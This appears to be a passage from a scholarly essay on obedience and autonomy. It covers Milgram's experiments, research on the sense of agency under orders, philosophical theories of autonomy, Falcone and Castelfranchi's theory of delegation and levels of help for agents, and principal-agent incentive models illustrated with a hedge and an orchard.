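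Critics of the agentic state also point out that only the last of the experimenter's four phrases is plainly an order, so people who saw themselves as instruments should have found it the hardest to resist. According to Grzyb and Dolinski, the first three generally worked, while the fourth always led to refusal. They reply that a polite request from an authority can amount to a command, and that the fourth phrase broke an earlier promise that volunteers could leave at any time. But in Milgram's 1963 account, the experimenter promises volunteers only that they can keep the money. A better reply is that the experimenter used the fourth phrase only on people who had just resisted the other three, so it would probably have failed more often whatever its wording.

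Direct tests of engaged followership have had mixed results. In *Engaged followership and toxic science*, Birney, Reicher and colleagues (2022) gave people an online version of Milgram's task, described as either neuroscience or social science. They expected people to complete more trials for neuroscience, because it is closer to the popular idea of a science. People did so in two studies but not in a third.

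Devotion to science does not seem to be necessary for obedience. Grzyb and Dolinski cite research in which people obeyed just as often when the memory study was presented as a commercial marketing test. Milgram also moved his equipment to a shabby office in Bridgeport and presented the study as the work of a private firm doing research for industry. In that version, 48 per cent of participants obeyed to the end, and Milgram did not consider this significantly lower than the rate at Yale.

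Another possibility is that people dreaded a confrontation. Grzyb and Dolinski describe an analysis that divides Milgram's conditions by whether someone had to clash openly with the experimenter to stop. On average, about 55 per cent of people went to the end in the conditions that required a clash, compared with about 11 per cent in those that didn't.

Fear of a row fits the people who secretly gave weak shocks better than the other two explanations do. They were hardly in an agentic state, since they had decided for themselves to disobey, and they can't have been very committed to the research, since they were ruining its data. They wanted to spare the learner without having a row. But fear of a row doesn't explain why they cared about the experimenter's wishes at all, which still seems to require some respect for his authority or his project.

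Grzyb and Dolinski tested their own addition to Milgram's theory, that people obey less when they feel partly responsible for the learner's mistakes. They had half their participants teach the learner the word pairs before testing him. Of these, 31 out of 40 continued to 150 volts, where the experiment ended, compared with 36 of the 40 who only tested him, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the participants who had taught him needed significantly more prompts from the experimenter, which suggests that they were more reluctant to continue.

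### Doubts about the procedure, and Burger's replication

It is hard to know how many volunteers believed the shocks were real. Caspar, Christensen and colleagues (2016), in *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain*, point out that an actor faked the learner's pain and that some volunteers may have sensed this was a simulation. Milgram asked his first 40 volunteers how painful the last shocks were, and their average answer was 13.42 on a 14-point scale. This suggests that they believed in the shocks, although a man who had suspected a trick might not have wanted to admit it after playing along. Grzyb and Dolinski note that the experimenter sometimes used arguments that weren't in his script, so the results partly reflect improvised persuasion.

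The treatment of the volunteers caused more lasting trouble. One man laughed so convulsively that the experimenter had to stop the session. Ethics boards later discouraged researchers from repeating the work. Elms (2009), who had been Milgram's research assistant, calls Jerry Burger's attempt the first published close replication in the United States in several decades.

Burger reduced the risk by ending the experiment at 150 volts, where the learner first demands to be released. He chose this point because, in Milgram's version, 26 of the 33 people who went beyond it had continued to the end. He also screened out people who were likely to find the experience distressing, and told the others repeatedly that they could leave and keep their money. In his basic condition, 70 per cent of the 40 people were ready to go on past 150 volts, compared with 82.5 per cent in Milgram's version.

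Elms questioned how closely Burger's study replicated Milgram's. Its results suggest that people today are still willing to override a first demand to stop. To conclude that they would also go to 450 volts, one has to assume that they would behave like Milgram's volunteers for another 20 switches.

### How it feels to follow an order

Psychologists use "sense of agency" for the feeling of controlling one's own actions and, through them, events in the outside world. If orders weaken this feeling, people who say they were "only obeying orders" may be describing a real experience as well as making an excuse.

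Caspar and colleagues tested this without actors. Volunteers worked in pairs and took turns as the victim, so both knew what the other would suffer. In some pairs, the person at the keyboard could press one key to take money from the victim or another to take nothing. In other pairs, the first key gave the victim a painful electric shock and earned the person who pressed it extra money. The person at the keyboard chose freely in one condition, and in the other an experimenter stood beside her and told her which key to press.

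A tone sounded 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds after each key press, and she estimated the delay. People tend to perceive this delay as shorter when they acted intentionally than when something else moved their hand, so a longer estimate suggests a weaker sense of agency. Estimates are also harder to adjust for appearances than answers to a direct question.

People who chose freely harmed their partners in just over half of the 60 rounds. Their estimates averaged 370 milliseconds, compared with 437 under orders. In a second experiment, which used only shocks, the averages were 366 and about 425. Electrodes on the scalp also showed a weaker early brain response to the tone under orders. On average, these participants said they had felt 87 per cent responsible when they chose freely, 35 per cent under orders, and 18 per cent in a comparison condition with passive movements.

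Caspar and colleagues conclude that obeying may feel closer to being moved than to acting freely. But people rated themselves about twice as responsible for what they did on orders as for passive movements, which complicates the comparison. Orders also had much the same effect on the time estimates when people were told to do no harm. The estimates therefore seem to reflect being told what to do, and they don't show that conscience had stopped working.

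A follow-up from the same group, *Only giving orders*, again found a weaker sense of agency in people who received orders. In its first experiment, people who gave the orders also had a weaker sense of agency than people who chose freely and pressed the key themselves, so an order may leave neither person feeling fully in control of the result. In a brain-imaging study, *The obedient mind and the volitional brain*, Caspar, Beyer and colleagues found that people with more activity in part of the medial frontal cortex kept a stronger sense of agency under orders. Because these results come from a single group, they are less convincing than similar results from independent laboratories would be.

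### Whether obeying forfeits autonomy

A person can feel in control without being autonomous. A fanatical soldier, for example, may feel fully in control while he does whatever his commander says. Philosophers have asked instead whether a person can accept someone's authority and still govern himself.

Robert Paul Wolff argued in *In Defense of Anarchism* (1970) that he cannot. For Wolff, autonomy means deciding for oneself what one ought to do, which is a stronger requirement than setting one's own goals. His argument runs roughly as follows:

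1. People can reason about what to do, so they are responsible for their actions and have a duty to make their own decisions about them.
2. Authority is the right to command and to be obeyed.
3. To obey is to do what someone says *because he says so*.
4. An autonomous person may do what someone tells him, but only because he has judged for himself that he should.
5. So an autonomous person cannot accept that anyone has authority over him.

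Wolff gives the example of a passenger on a sinking ship who follows the captain's instructions about the lifeboats because confusion would endanger everybody. The passenger isn't obeying in Wolff's sense, because he would have done the same if a sensible stranger had given the instructions. Wolff concludes that no state can have legitimate authority over autonomous people except, in principle, a direct democracy in which everyone has agreed to every law.

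Joseph Raz replied to this kind of argument in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He thinks that Wolff overlooks the possibility that someone's own reasons may favour deferring to another person:

1. People have reasons for acting, whether or not they can work out what those reasons require. A sick man has reason to take the right dose even if he doesn't know what it is.
2. Sometimes a person will do better by his own reasons if he follows someone else's directives than if he tries to weigh the reasons himself.
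3. In such cases he has good reason to treat the directives as binding, and to let them replace his own calculation instead of adding them to it.
4. So accepting authority can be a way of acting on one's own reasons.

Wolff would reject the third step. If a patient treats his doctor's instruction as only one more piece of evidence, he still makes up his own mind, and Wolff would not object. But Raz thinks this often defeats the purpose. A patient who knows less than his doctor and adjusts every dose to fit his own opinion will probably get more doses wrong.

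Raz seems right about everyday deference, but his argument doesn't justify obeying people in authority on every question. The experimenter probably knew better than the volunteers how to run a memory test, but he was no better at judging whether to go on shocking a man who was begging to be let out. On that question, obeying him did not help the volunteers act on their own reasons, so by Raz's standard he had no authority over them.

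People have to notice when an authority goes beyond its limits. Milgram describes a nurse, whom he calls Karen Dontz, who knew how to challenge a doctor's order at work. If he ordered an unusually large dose, she could ask twice whether he meant it and then go to a supervisor. She could remember doing so about once in six years. In the laboratory, she said, she didn't know what rights she had. She raised her doubts with the experimenter, accepted his answers and went on to 450 volts.

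### When a desire is a person's own

Obedience can also involve desires that a person would rather not have. The endorsement test from the house sale goes back to Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), which distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a drug, from second-order desires, which are desires about those desires. An unwilling addict wishes he did not want the drug, like the smoker who wishes he did not want a cigarette. When he takes it, Frankfurt says, a force other than his own drives him. A willing addict is glad to act on the same desire, and so makes it his own.

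The businessman who muttered "Oh God, let's stop it" resembles the unwilling addict. He had a desire to comply, but he did not want to act on it. A volunteer like those Haslam and Reicher describe would have been content to go on because he thought the research was worth it. Even if both men gave the same shocks, on Frankfurt's account only the second would have made the goal his own.

Gerald Dworkin developed a related view, most fully in *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988). He treats autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's desires and either accept them or try to change them. A person has this capacity over a stretch of life, so giving in to one unwanted desire need not destroy it. An anxious volunteer could therefore keep his autonomy in Dworkin's sense while acting on a desire that Frankfurt would not call his own.

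Both views face the same objection as in the house sale, since other people can shape the reflection too. The willing volunteer endorsed what he was doing because Milgram had lied to him about its purpose. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), the philosopher Alfred Mele gives a more extreme example. Ann has become a devoted scholar through years of her own choices. Beth has other interests until brainwashers secretly give her Ann's values overnight. Both women now endorse their devotion to work, but Beth's does not seem to be her own in the way Ann's is.

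Frankfurt did not accept this conclusion. He thought that once a person fully identifies with a desire, it doesn't matter how she came to have it. In earlier work, Dworkin had taken the objection more seriously and required the reflection itself to be free of influences such as hypnosis and manipulation.

John Christman went further in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) and made the history of a desire part of the test. Roughly, a desire is a person's own if she did not resist the process that gave it to her, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention to it, provided she could reflect properly. Beth would probably fail this test, because the old Beth would have fought the brainwashers.

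The test is harder to apply to the desire to obey. Milgram observes that a parent who tells a child not to hit smaller children is also teaching the child to obey parents. If he is right, a volunteer's conscience and his obedience have much the same origin, so a simple appeal to their history won't show that one is more truly his than the other. Christman could ask which of them the volunteer would keep once he understood where they came from. But a strict enough upbringing might also teach him to approve of strict upbringings. To rule out approval produced this way, Christman needs an independent account of what it is to reflect properly.

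### Serving a principal while keeping one's own goals

Like the broker, Milgram's volunteers were usually autonomous about some goals and agents for others, although he treats autonomy and the agentic state as alternatives that a person switches between. They chose to take part, and then voluntarily adopted the experimenter's goal of testing the learner. They had almost no discretion, because the experimenter had fixed the words, the order and the size of every shock. But they still had goals of their own, such as keeping their promise, being polite and not hurting anyone, and without these they would have had little reason to tremble.

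The conflict was especially plain in a woman whom Milgram calls Elinor Rosenblum. As she read the test words, she stressed the right answer in the hope that the learner would notice, and she tried to press the switches very lightly. She told the experimenter that she was shaking and asked to stop. She still continued to the end and gave the 450-volt shock three times. Her own goal affected how she carried out the task but did not stop her from doing it.

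Having goals of one's own is therefore not enough to make refusal likely. Milgram noticed that some of the men who obeyed had the same fears as those who stopped. In one variation, two other apparent volunteers refused first, and a man who then refused said he hadn't thought of stopping until they put the idea in his mind. Although he had always been free to leave, he was in a similar position to a robot that never recharges because recharging isn't on its list of goals.

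## A client and a contractor: how much of a task is left open

Most people who do a job for someone else decide more of it than Milgram's volunteers could. In the 1990s Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone, of the Italian National Research Council's Institute of Psychology, developed a theory of how much one party hands over when delegating a task to another.

*Towards a theory of delegation for agent-based systems* (1998) presents a theory intended mainly for people who design software agents, and gives three reasons for it. First, one common notion of an agent is something that performs a task on somebody's behalf, which presupposes delegation. Second, different kinds of delegation leave an agent with different amounts of autonomy. Third, cooperation needs one party to delegate a goal and another to adopt it. A year later, Falcone and Castelfranchi divided both delegation and help into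 levels in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*.

They call the principal the client, or A, and the agent the contractor, or B. Suppose A is Agnes and B is her neighbour Bruno. The long laurel hedge along the street in front of both their houses has grown so tall that Agnes's kitchen is dark.

In this theory, a task is a pair τ = (α, g), where α is an action and g is its result. Here α is cutting the top off the hedge, and g is a hedge a metre and a half high. The two belong together because anyone who asks for an action is also asking for some result of it, and a request for a result is also a request for some action that will produce it, even if the person asking doesn't know which action.

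### Relying on a neighbour, and making a contract with him

Delegation in this theory doesn't require anyone to say anything. Every June Bruno cuts the whole hedge, including Agnes's part, because he can't stand an uneven hedge. Agnes knows this and leaves her own shears in the shed. Falcone and Castelfranchi call this "weak delegation", and it has six conditions:

1. Agnes wants the hedge cut.
2. She believes that Bruno is able to cut it.
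3. She believes that he will cut it in time and, since he is a person rather than a machine, that he intends to.
4. She would rather he cut it than do it herself.
5. She makes it her goal that he cut it.
6. As long as she has that goal, she also aims not to cut it herself.

The first four conditions make up her trust in Bruno, and the last two make up her decision to rely on him. The fourth uses "preference" in a technical sense, to mean that she thinks she depends on him, either for the task itself or for something larger. For example, she may be able to cut a hedge herself, but not to cut it and finish her tax return on the same Saturday.

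Bruno doesn't need to know any of this. Because the delegation exists only in Agnes's mind, she could also delegate weakly to something without a mind, such as a timer that waters her plants. In the terms used for the house sale, Bruno is not her agent, since he isn't cutting the hedge for her. If he moves away in May, her kitchen will be dark, but she will have no grounds for complaint.

*Delegation as a communicative act* defines delegation more narrowly, as something that one party communicates to another. This definition is closer to how most people use the word, and under it Agnes has delegated nothing. The wider definition is useful because it shows what relying on someone has in common with hiring them. In both cases the client's plan includes somebody else's action and fails if that person doesn't act.

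"Strict delegation" requires an agreement. Before Agnes asks Bruno to cut the hedge, she must want it cut, think him able to do it and prefer him to do it, and he must think himself able to do it too. Once he has agreed, the conditions of weak delegation still hold, and there are some new ones:

- Bruno believes that Agnes wants the hedge cut.
- He intends to cut it.
- He has committed himself to Agnes to cut it for her.
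- All of this is a matter of mutual belief, meaning roughly that each of them believes it, believes that the other believes it, and so on.

Falcone and Castelfranchi call this relationship a contract, in which Agnes's strict delegation and Bruno's "strict adoption" cannot exist without each other. Adoption can also be one-sided. For example, Bruno might notice the dark kitchen and cut the hedge for Agnes's sake without telling her.

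The commitment matters most when circumstances change. Under weak delegation, the light in Agnes's kitchen depends on whether Bruno still minds an uneven hedge. Once he has agreed to do the job, she can hold him to it even if he no longer cares how the hedge looks. But if Agnes decides she likes the shade, he should drop the goal, because someone who adopts another person's goal has it only as long as that person does.

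The list of mutual beliefs seems too demanding because it requires Agnes to believe that Bruno will finish in time. People regularly hire builders they expect to be late, and they still have a contract. The list also doesn't include a price or anything else that would explain why Bruno agreed.

### From a list of steps to an open request

How much Bruno can decide depends largely on how much Agnes has specified. Falcone and Castelfranchi describe a range from closed delegation, in which the client specifies the task completely, to open delegation, in which she specifies as little as possible. They treat conditional instructions separately, because these can also leave open whether to act at all.

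| What Agnes tells Bruno | Kind of delegation | What she leaves to him |
|---|---|---|
| On Saturday at ten, take the electric trimmer and cut the top level at a metre and a half, from the gate to the lamp post | closed | carrying out the steps |
| Bring the hedge down to a metre and a half | partly open | the day, the tools and the order of work |
| Get some light into my kitchen | open | all of that, and whether to cut the hedge at all |
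| If the hedge grows above two metres while I'm away, cut it to a metre and a half | conditional, with a definite condition | finding out whether it has grown that high |
| Cut the hedge if it needs it | open conditional | what counts as needing it, and when |

Even the definite condition gives Bruno some discretion. He has to test whether it holds, and a test can be complicated enough to need its own plan. With the open conditional, he also chooses when to act, and Agnes may not know when that is.

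When Agnes asks only for light, she leaves Bruno much of the thinking as well as the work. He has to look for ways to get light into the kitchen, choose one and plan how to do it. Falcone and Castelfranchi call these steps "meta-actions". They call the decisions she leaves to him "discretion", as in the house sale.

Agnes might leave the task open because she doesn't care how Bruno does it, or because she knows nothing about hedges. Falcone and Castelfranchi stress another reason, the client's limited knowledge of conditions where and when the work is done. If Agnes spends June in Portugal, she can't know that wasps have nested by the lamp post, that it will rain on Saturday, or that somebody will park a van against the hedge. She could add instructions for rain and wasps, but she would have to guess everything else that might happen, and being an expert gardener would not help her much.

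Even the strictest list of steps therefore leaves some of the task open, though it can come close to completely closed delegation. If the trimmer catches on a piece of wire, Bruno has to notice and stop, whether or not the list mentions wire. Falcone and Castelfranchi conclude that delegating to an autonomous agent always leaves something open, because the agent must at least monitor its own actions and adapt them as it goes.

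Openness also means that nobody may know the whole plan. Agnes wants the light because she is going to grow basil on the windowsill, but she hasn't told Bruno, and he hasn't told her how he will get the light in. This lets either of them change their own part of the plan without consulting the other, but one may spoil the other's part without realising.

Falcone and Castelfranchi define a task's openness by what the client or the contractor believes, so the two may disagree about how open it was. Agnes may have meant exactly a metre and a half, while Bruno took the figure as a rough guide.

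### Who checks the work

A plan usually includes some checks that its steps have worked, and the client can delegate these too. Falcone and Castelfranchi list four possibilities, which for the hedge might be:

- Bruno measures the hedge himself and reports back.
- Agnes's daughter comes round with a tape measure.
- Nobody checks.
- Agnes looks at the hedge when she gets home.

Agnes does not have to say which of these she has chosen. Bruno may be able to tell from their roles or earlier dealings. If she inspected the hedge last year, he will expect her to do it again.

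According to Falcone and Castelfranchi, Bruno is more autonomous from Agnes in a task when the task is more open, when she gives up more checks or passes them to him, and when she leaves more decisions to him. Autonomy in this sense is mostly discretion, as described in the house sale, plus freedom from inspection. It is a relationship between Bruno and Agnes rather than a property of Bruno alone, which fits the claim in Castelfranchi's *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (1995) that autonomy is relational.

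In *The human in the loop of a delegated agent*, Falcone and Castelfranchi (2001) later added other factors, including how far the contractor may start or reopen negotiations. If Bruno may ring Agnes in Portugal to suggest a different height, he has more say over the job than if her instructions are final.

These factors have no common scale. Suppose one year Agnes asks only for light but sends her daughter to inspect the hedge every evening. The next year she gives Bruno the full list of steps, and nobody checks. He makes more decisions in the first year and has less supervision in the second. The theory describes both arrangements well, but it doesn't determine in which year he is more autonomous. Openness and delegated decisions also overlap, because a client who makes a task more open usually delegates more decisions by doing so. Adding the factors up would therefore risk counting the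 same freedom twice.

### Executive, planning and goal autonomy

Falcone and Castelfranchi note that "autonomy" can also mean self-sufficiency, which came up as independence in the discussion of the factory robot. When the word concerns actions and goals instead, they distinguish three levels:

- With *executive autonomy*, Bruno decides only how to carry out a plan that Agnes has completely specified.
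- With *planning autonomy*, Agnes sets the goal and Bruno chooses the plan.
- With *goal autonomy*, Bruno can have or find goals himself.

They then set goal autonomy aside and ignore any goals of the contractor's own. This keeps the theory manageable. But in the terms used for the house sale, only goal autonomy is autonomy, and the other two levels are degrees of discretion.

Planning autonomy and goal autonomy can be hard to tell apart, because planning involves forming subgoals. If Bruno decides he needs a ladder, he sets himself the goal of borrowing one, and Agnes may never hear about it. But he wants the ladder only because she wants light, so this is still planning autonomy.

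Falcone and Castelfranchi define goal autonomy as being "allowed to have/find goals", which sounds odd when the contractor is a person. Agnes can forbid Bruno to even out the hedge in her garden, but she can't stop him from wanting to. The definition fits a program better, since its designer can decide whether it has any goals besides those its user gives it.

### Doing more than the client asked, or something different

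A contractor who understands why the client wants a job done can sometimes improve on the request. Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguish five levels of help. To illustrate them, suppose Agnes has asked Bruno to cut her part of the hedge down to a metre and a half with the electric trimmer, and plans to take the clippings to the tip herself.

- *Literal help*: Bruno cuts the hedge to a metre and a half with the trimmer and goes home.
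- *Over-help*: He also takes the clippings to the tip. He hasn't changed Agnes's plan, but he has carried out more of it than she asked.
- *Critical help*: He gets the hedge to a metre and a half but uses hand shears, because the trimmer would shred the large laurel leaves.
- *Critical over-help*: He uses the shears and also takes the clippings to the tip.
- *Hyper-critical help*: He sees that the council has put a bus stop outside Agnes's house since she left. People waiting there could look over a lower hedge straight into her kitchen. So he thins the hedge out but leaves it tall. He hasn't done what she asked, and she will get only some of the light she wanted, but he has protected her privacy, which she did not know was at risk.

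In *Delegation-based conflicts between client and contractor*, Falcone and Castelfranchi (2000) also consider "sub help", in which the contractor does less than the client delegated. For example, Bruno might cut only the stretch in front of the kitchen window.

Falcone and Castelfranchi think that a real collaborator, unlike a tool, should be able to depart from a client's request. The client's knowledge is limited, so what she asks for may be impossible, useless or harmful to her other goals. To help her beyond what she literally asked for, the contractor has to work out what those goals are and think of other ways to serve them. Falcone and Castelfranchi also acknowledge that the better a contractor is at thinking for itself, the less readily it obeys and the more likely it is to produce something the client did not expect.

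They say that a contractor can either propose a different plan or carry it out directly, but the five levels do not distinguish between the two. The difference would matter a great deal to Agnes. If Bruno rings her about the bus stop, she can choose between light and privacy herself. If he thins the hedge without asking, he has made that choice for her, though he can still cut it down later if she objects. If he had cut it too low, she would have had to wait for it to grow back.

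### When the help is unwelcome

Falcone and Castelfranchi call disagreements that arise from the contractor's wish to help "collaborative conflicts". Most end quickly, because the contractor means well and the client has usually "entitled" him to help in this way, meaning both know she has committed herself not to oppose it or be surprised by it. For example, if Bruno has taken the clippings to the tip for the last five years, Agnes has little reason to object when he does it again.

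Some of these conflicts are more serious, and one cause is poor coordination. Agnes may have promised the clippings to her sister for compost, and Bruno's trip to the tip has spoiled that part of her plan. Or she may already have paid a firm to collect them, and his trip wasted time. He couldn't have known, because she told him only about his own part.

The two may also disagree about what an action will achieve. Bruno thinks thinning the hedge will let in enough light. Agnes tried this three years ago, and new shoots filled the gaps within weeks.

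Other conflicts are about role and status. Even if the kitchen turns out both light and private, Agnes may feel it was not Bruno's place to decide how much of it people at a bus stop can see. Falcone and Castelfranchi mention this kind of conflict but do not analyse it, because it goes beyond the structure of plans. The omission is important because a theory based on plans has more difficulty explaining Agnes's anger when the result is good than when it is bad.

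The levels of help also depend on the contractor's motive, which the client can't see. Suppose thinning the hedge takes an hour and cutting it takes all day. Bruno might leave it tall to protect Agnes's privacy or to get home early. Either way, the hedge would look the same, and he could give her the same explanation. Falcone and Castelfranchi leave out conflicts arising from the helper's personal interests, so their levels work best when the client can assume he means well. With a hired contractor she often can't, so she has to rely more on the terms of the contract.

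### Autonomy as a share in the decision

K. Suzanne Barber and Cheryl Martin of the University of Texas at Austin designed their measure of autonomy, mentioned earlier in connection with the factory robot, for programs that work together. *Autonomy of Decision-Makers in Coalitions* (Barber and Martin, 2002) defines an agent's degree of autonomy with respect to a goal as the degree to which the process of deciding how to pursue that goal is free from intervention by others.

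They apply this to one goal at a time. They suggest that people who argue about whether a thermostat is autonomous are thinking of different goals. The thermostat keeps a room within a range of temperatures by itself, but it does not choose the range.

*Adaptive decision-making frameworks for dynamic multi-agent organizational change* (Martin and Barber, 2006) describes each arrangement by three sets (D, G, C). D contains those who make the decisions, G the goals they decide about, and C those who must carry the decisions out. If Agnes plans the work on the hedge and Bruno does it, D contains only Agnes, C contains only Bruno, and G contains the goal of getting light into her kitchen. Members of C commit in advance to accepting tasks and incur a penalty if they refuse one.

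In slides on the same subject, Barber, Martin and Graser (2002) use a scale from 0, for pure obedience, to 1, for planning alone. In the 1999 version of the measure, as Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe describe it, autonomy shrinks in proportion to the number of participants, so *n* participants with equal shares might each score 1/*n*. Suppose the hedge also runs past the house of a third neighbour, Carla:

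| Who decides how to get light into the kitchen | Agnes | Bruno | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agnes alone | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Agnes and Bruno together | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| All three together | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Bruno alone | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A single number is easier to compare and adjust than Falcone and Castelfranchi's list of factors. Martin and Barber describe their representation as giving a program a "knob to turn". But a share in a decision can differ from influence over it. Their full representation allows some decision-makers to have more weight than others. Suppose that Agnes has 60 per cent of the votes, Bruno 30 and Carla 10, and that the majority wins. Agnes would decide everything, and Bruno would have no influence despite his 30 per cent. *How Much Power Does a Voter Have?* makes this point about three political parties with the same percentages.

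If the votes were split 40, 35 and 25, any two neighbours could outvote the third, so all three would have equal power. If decisions had to be unanimous, Carla could block any of them with her 10 per cent. Martin and Barber deliberately leave the voting or negotiating procedure out of their representation so that it can cover many of them, and they leave veto power to future work. Their numbers are therefore a better guide to who takes part in a decision than to who determines its outcome.

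The measure also does not reflect how much there is to decide. Bruno would score 1 for choosing which end of the hedge to start from, and also 1 for choosing whether to replace it with a fence. Barber and Martin could treat these as separate goals and ask how important each one is, as they suggest for the thermostat. But someone would then have to judge that importance, and the scores alone would not show how autonomous Bruno is.

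Deception raises a further difficulty. Barber and Martin distinguish three ways of intervening with an agent: changing its environment, influencing its beliefs, and controlling its decisions about goals and subgoals. Their measure covers only the third. If Agnes falsely tells Bruno that the council bans hedges over a metre and a half, he will probably choose that height and still score 1. Martin and Barber reply that anyone who receives information still has to interpret it, so influence over beliefs affects autonomy only indirectly. This is reasonable if Bruno can easily ring the council, but much less so if Agnes is his only source.

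The two approaches treat inspection differently. On Martin and Barber's measure, Bruno would score 1 in the year when Agnes asked only for light and her daughter came every evening, because he alone decided how to do the job. He would score 0 in the year of the detailed list and no inspections. Whether the daughter inspects the work does not affect either score, and Martin and Barber leave "check-off requirements" to future work. Falcone and Castelfranchi take account of checking, but their approach does not produce a single number.

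### Changing the arrangement during the job

"Adjustable autonomy" means changing how much autonomy an agent has as the situation changes. For Falcone and Castelfranchi, either side can make the adjustment. Agnes can send stricter instructions halfway through the job or stop asking for photographs. Bruno can narrow the task by asking her to choose a height she had left to him, if he doesn't feel competent to judge. He can also widen it by over-helping. *Collaborative Autonomy* applies this to a social robot that narrows or widens the tasks people give it, depending partly on the mental states it attributes to them.

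How much a client delegates should depend on trust, and Falcone and Castelfranchi argue that trust has several parts. Agnes may be sure that Bruno can handle a trimmer but doubt his taste. She would then fix the height and shape of the hedge and let him choose the tools and the day.

Martin and Barber let programs change who makes the decisions while the system is running. For example, a program waiting for orders can eventually take the initiative if communication breaks down. In their experiments, no single arrangement worked best in every situation, and groups of programs that could change their arrangement did better than groups that could not. But all the programs had the same abilities, resources and expertise, so the results are less informative about cases like Agnes's, in which the client delegates partly because the contractor knows more or is closer to the work.

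The two approaches also differ on what happens when contact is lost. Martin and Barber represent each participant as having its own copy of a shared goal, so each can keep pursuing it alone. For Falcone and Castelfranchi, a contractor has an adopted goal only as long as the client has it, so if Bruno lost contact with Agnes, he would need to consider whether she still wanted the hedge cut.

Falcone and Castelfranchi left the question of how the levels should change over time to later work. Bruno faces that question if Agnes's phone is off when he sees the bus stop. He can follow her instructions, wait until he can reach her, or decide that she would not have given them if she had known about the stop.

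## A hired expert: incentive contracts and limits on discretion

Falcone and Castelfranchi mostly assumed that a contractor intends to help. Economists usually assume that the agent has her own goals and knows or does things the principal cannot see. In their principal-agent models, the principal can respond by paying her in a way that makes his goal worth pursuing, or by limiting what she may decide.

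Suppose Hugh has inherited an apple orchard. He lives in a city and knows nothing about apples, so he hires Petra, who has run orchards for twenty years. He wants the orchard to make money, while she wants a good income, free evenings and the chance to grow unusual varieties. Hugh can weigh the apples in October, but if there are few, he can't tell whether a late frost killed the blossom despite everything Petra did or because she stayed in bed instead of lighting the heaters.

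### What it costs to rely on someone else

Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, argue that an agent who cares about her own welfare will probably not always do what is best for the principal. They call the resulting costs "agency costs" and divide them into three parts:

- *Monitoring costs* are what the principal spends on keeping the agent in line. Hugh might pay a consultant £2,000 a year to inspect the trees.
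- *Bonding costs* are what the agent spends on reassuring the principal. Petra might pay £500 to have her accounts audited.
- The *residual loss* is what the principal still loses because the agent's decisions differ from the best ones for him. If Petra plants a row of purple apples that nobody buys, this might be £3,000.

The agency costs in this example come to £5,500. Only the first two parts appear on a bill. To work out the third, the residual loss, Hugh would have to know what a perfectly loyal manager would have done, and he hired Petra because he doesn't know that. Because this loss is measured by Hugh's welfare, Petra could cause one even if she followed all his instructions.

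Hugh would probably lose far more by running the orchard himself than he loses to agency costs, so these costs do not show that hiring Petra was a mistake. Jensen and Meckling think such costs arise in all cooperative work, including the writing of their own paper.

### Paying for results

On a fixed salary, Petra earns the same whether or not she gets up for the frost. Hugh could give her a share of the crop instead. In a simple model of this arrangement, output *x* is Petra's effort *e* plus random noise, such as the weather:

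x = e + noise

Her pay *w* is a fixed sum *f* plus a share *b* of the output:

w = f + bx

Each unit of effort adds one unit of output on average, and a unit of output is worth one unit of money. Effort costs Petra ce²/2, which means that every extra hour is harder than the last. She also dislikes uncertain pay. If *s* is the variance of the noise and *r* is her aversion to risk, the uncertainty is as bad for her as losing rb²s/2 for certain. The job is therefore worth this much to her:

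f + be − ce²/2 − rb²s/2

Hugh faces two constraints. Under the *participation constraint*, the job must be worth at least as much to Petra as her best alternative, or she will turn it down. Under the *incentive constraint*, Petra chooses whatever effort is best for her, because Hugh cannot see it. One more unit of effort earns her *b* and costs her *ce*, so she stops where the two are equal, at e = b/c.

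The fixed sum moves money between them without changing the total. Hugh can therefore set *f* just high enough for Petra to accept, and choose *b* to make the total surplus *S* as large as possible. *S* is the output minus the costs of effort and risk:

S = e − ce²/2 − rb²s/2

Replacing *e* with b/c gives:

S = b/c − b²/(2c) − rb²s/2

This is largest where its slope, 1/c − b/c − rbs, is zero. The best share is therefore:

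b = 1/(1 + rcs)

If *r*, *c* and *s* are all 1, the best share is 0.5.

| Petra's share | Her effort | Output minus cost of effort | Cost of risk | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.219 | 0.031 | 0.188 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.469 | 0.281 | 0.188 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

If Hugh could see Petra's effort, he could offer her a fixed sum for supplying one full unit. She would bear no risk, and the surplus would be 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Because he can't see her effort, they lose half of that surplus. Half of the loss is because Petra works less, and the other half is because her income depends on the weather.

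The share should be smaller when the measure is noisier. If the variance of the noise were 4 instead of 1, Petra's share would fall to 0.2. If she did not mind risk, she should keep the whole crop and pay Hugh a fixed rent, provided she could afford it.

Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, give a more general version of this formula. They also defend the assumption that pay rises in a straight line with output. If Hugh instead paid a bonus for a crop above 50 tonnes, it would stop motivating Petra once she was sure of reaching 50 or had given up hope of it. They had earlier proved that, under certain assumptions about risk and noise, a straight line is best if the agent can adjust her effort continuously as the results come in. They think the model fits pay over periods of up to about a year.

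### Work that is hard to measure

Petra also has to look after the trees. Good pruning may not show in the crop for years, and Hugh can't judge it. If he pays her for apples, she has a reason to spend less time on pruning.

Holmström and Milgrom extended the model to cover this kind of problem. Suppose crop work and pruning are equally valuable to Hugh, and Petra does some pruning without being paid extra for it. Let *k* represent how much work on one task raises the cost of work on the other. It is 0 if the tasks do not compete at all, and 1 if every hour on one simply replaces an hour on the other. With *c* = 1, their formula for the best share of the crop becomes:

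b = (1 − k)/(1 + rs(1 − k²))

With *r* and *s* still at 1, the best share is 0.5 when *k* is 0, about 0.29 when *k* is 0.5, and 0 when *k* is 1. If working on the crop made pruning easier, *k* would be negative and the share would rise. Better scales would not solve the problem either, because even if Hugh could measure the crop perfectly, so that *s* was 0, the best share would be only 1 − *k*.

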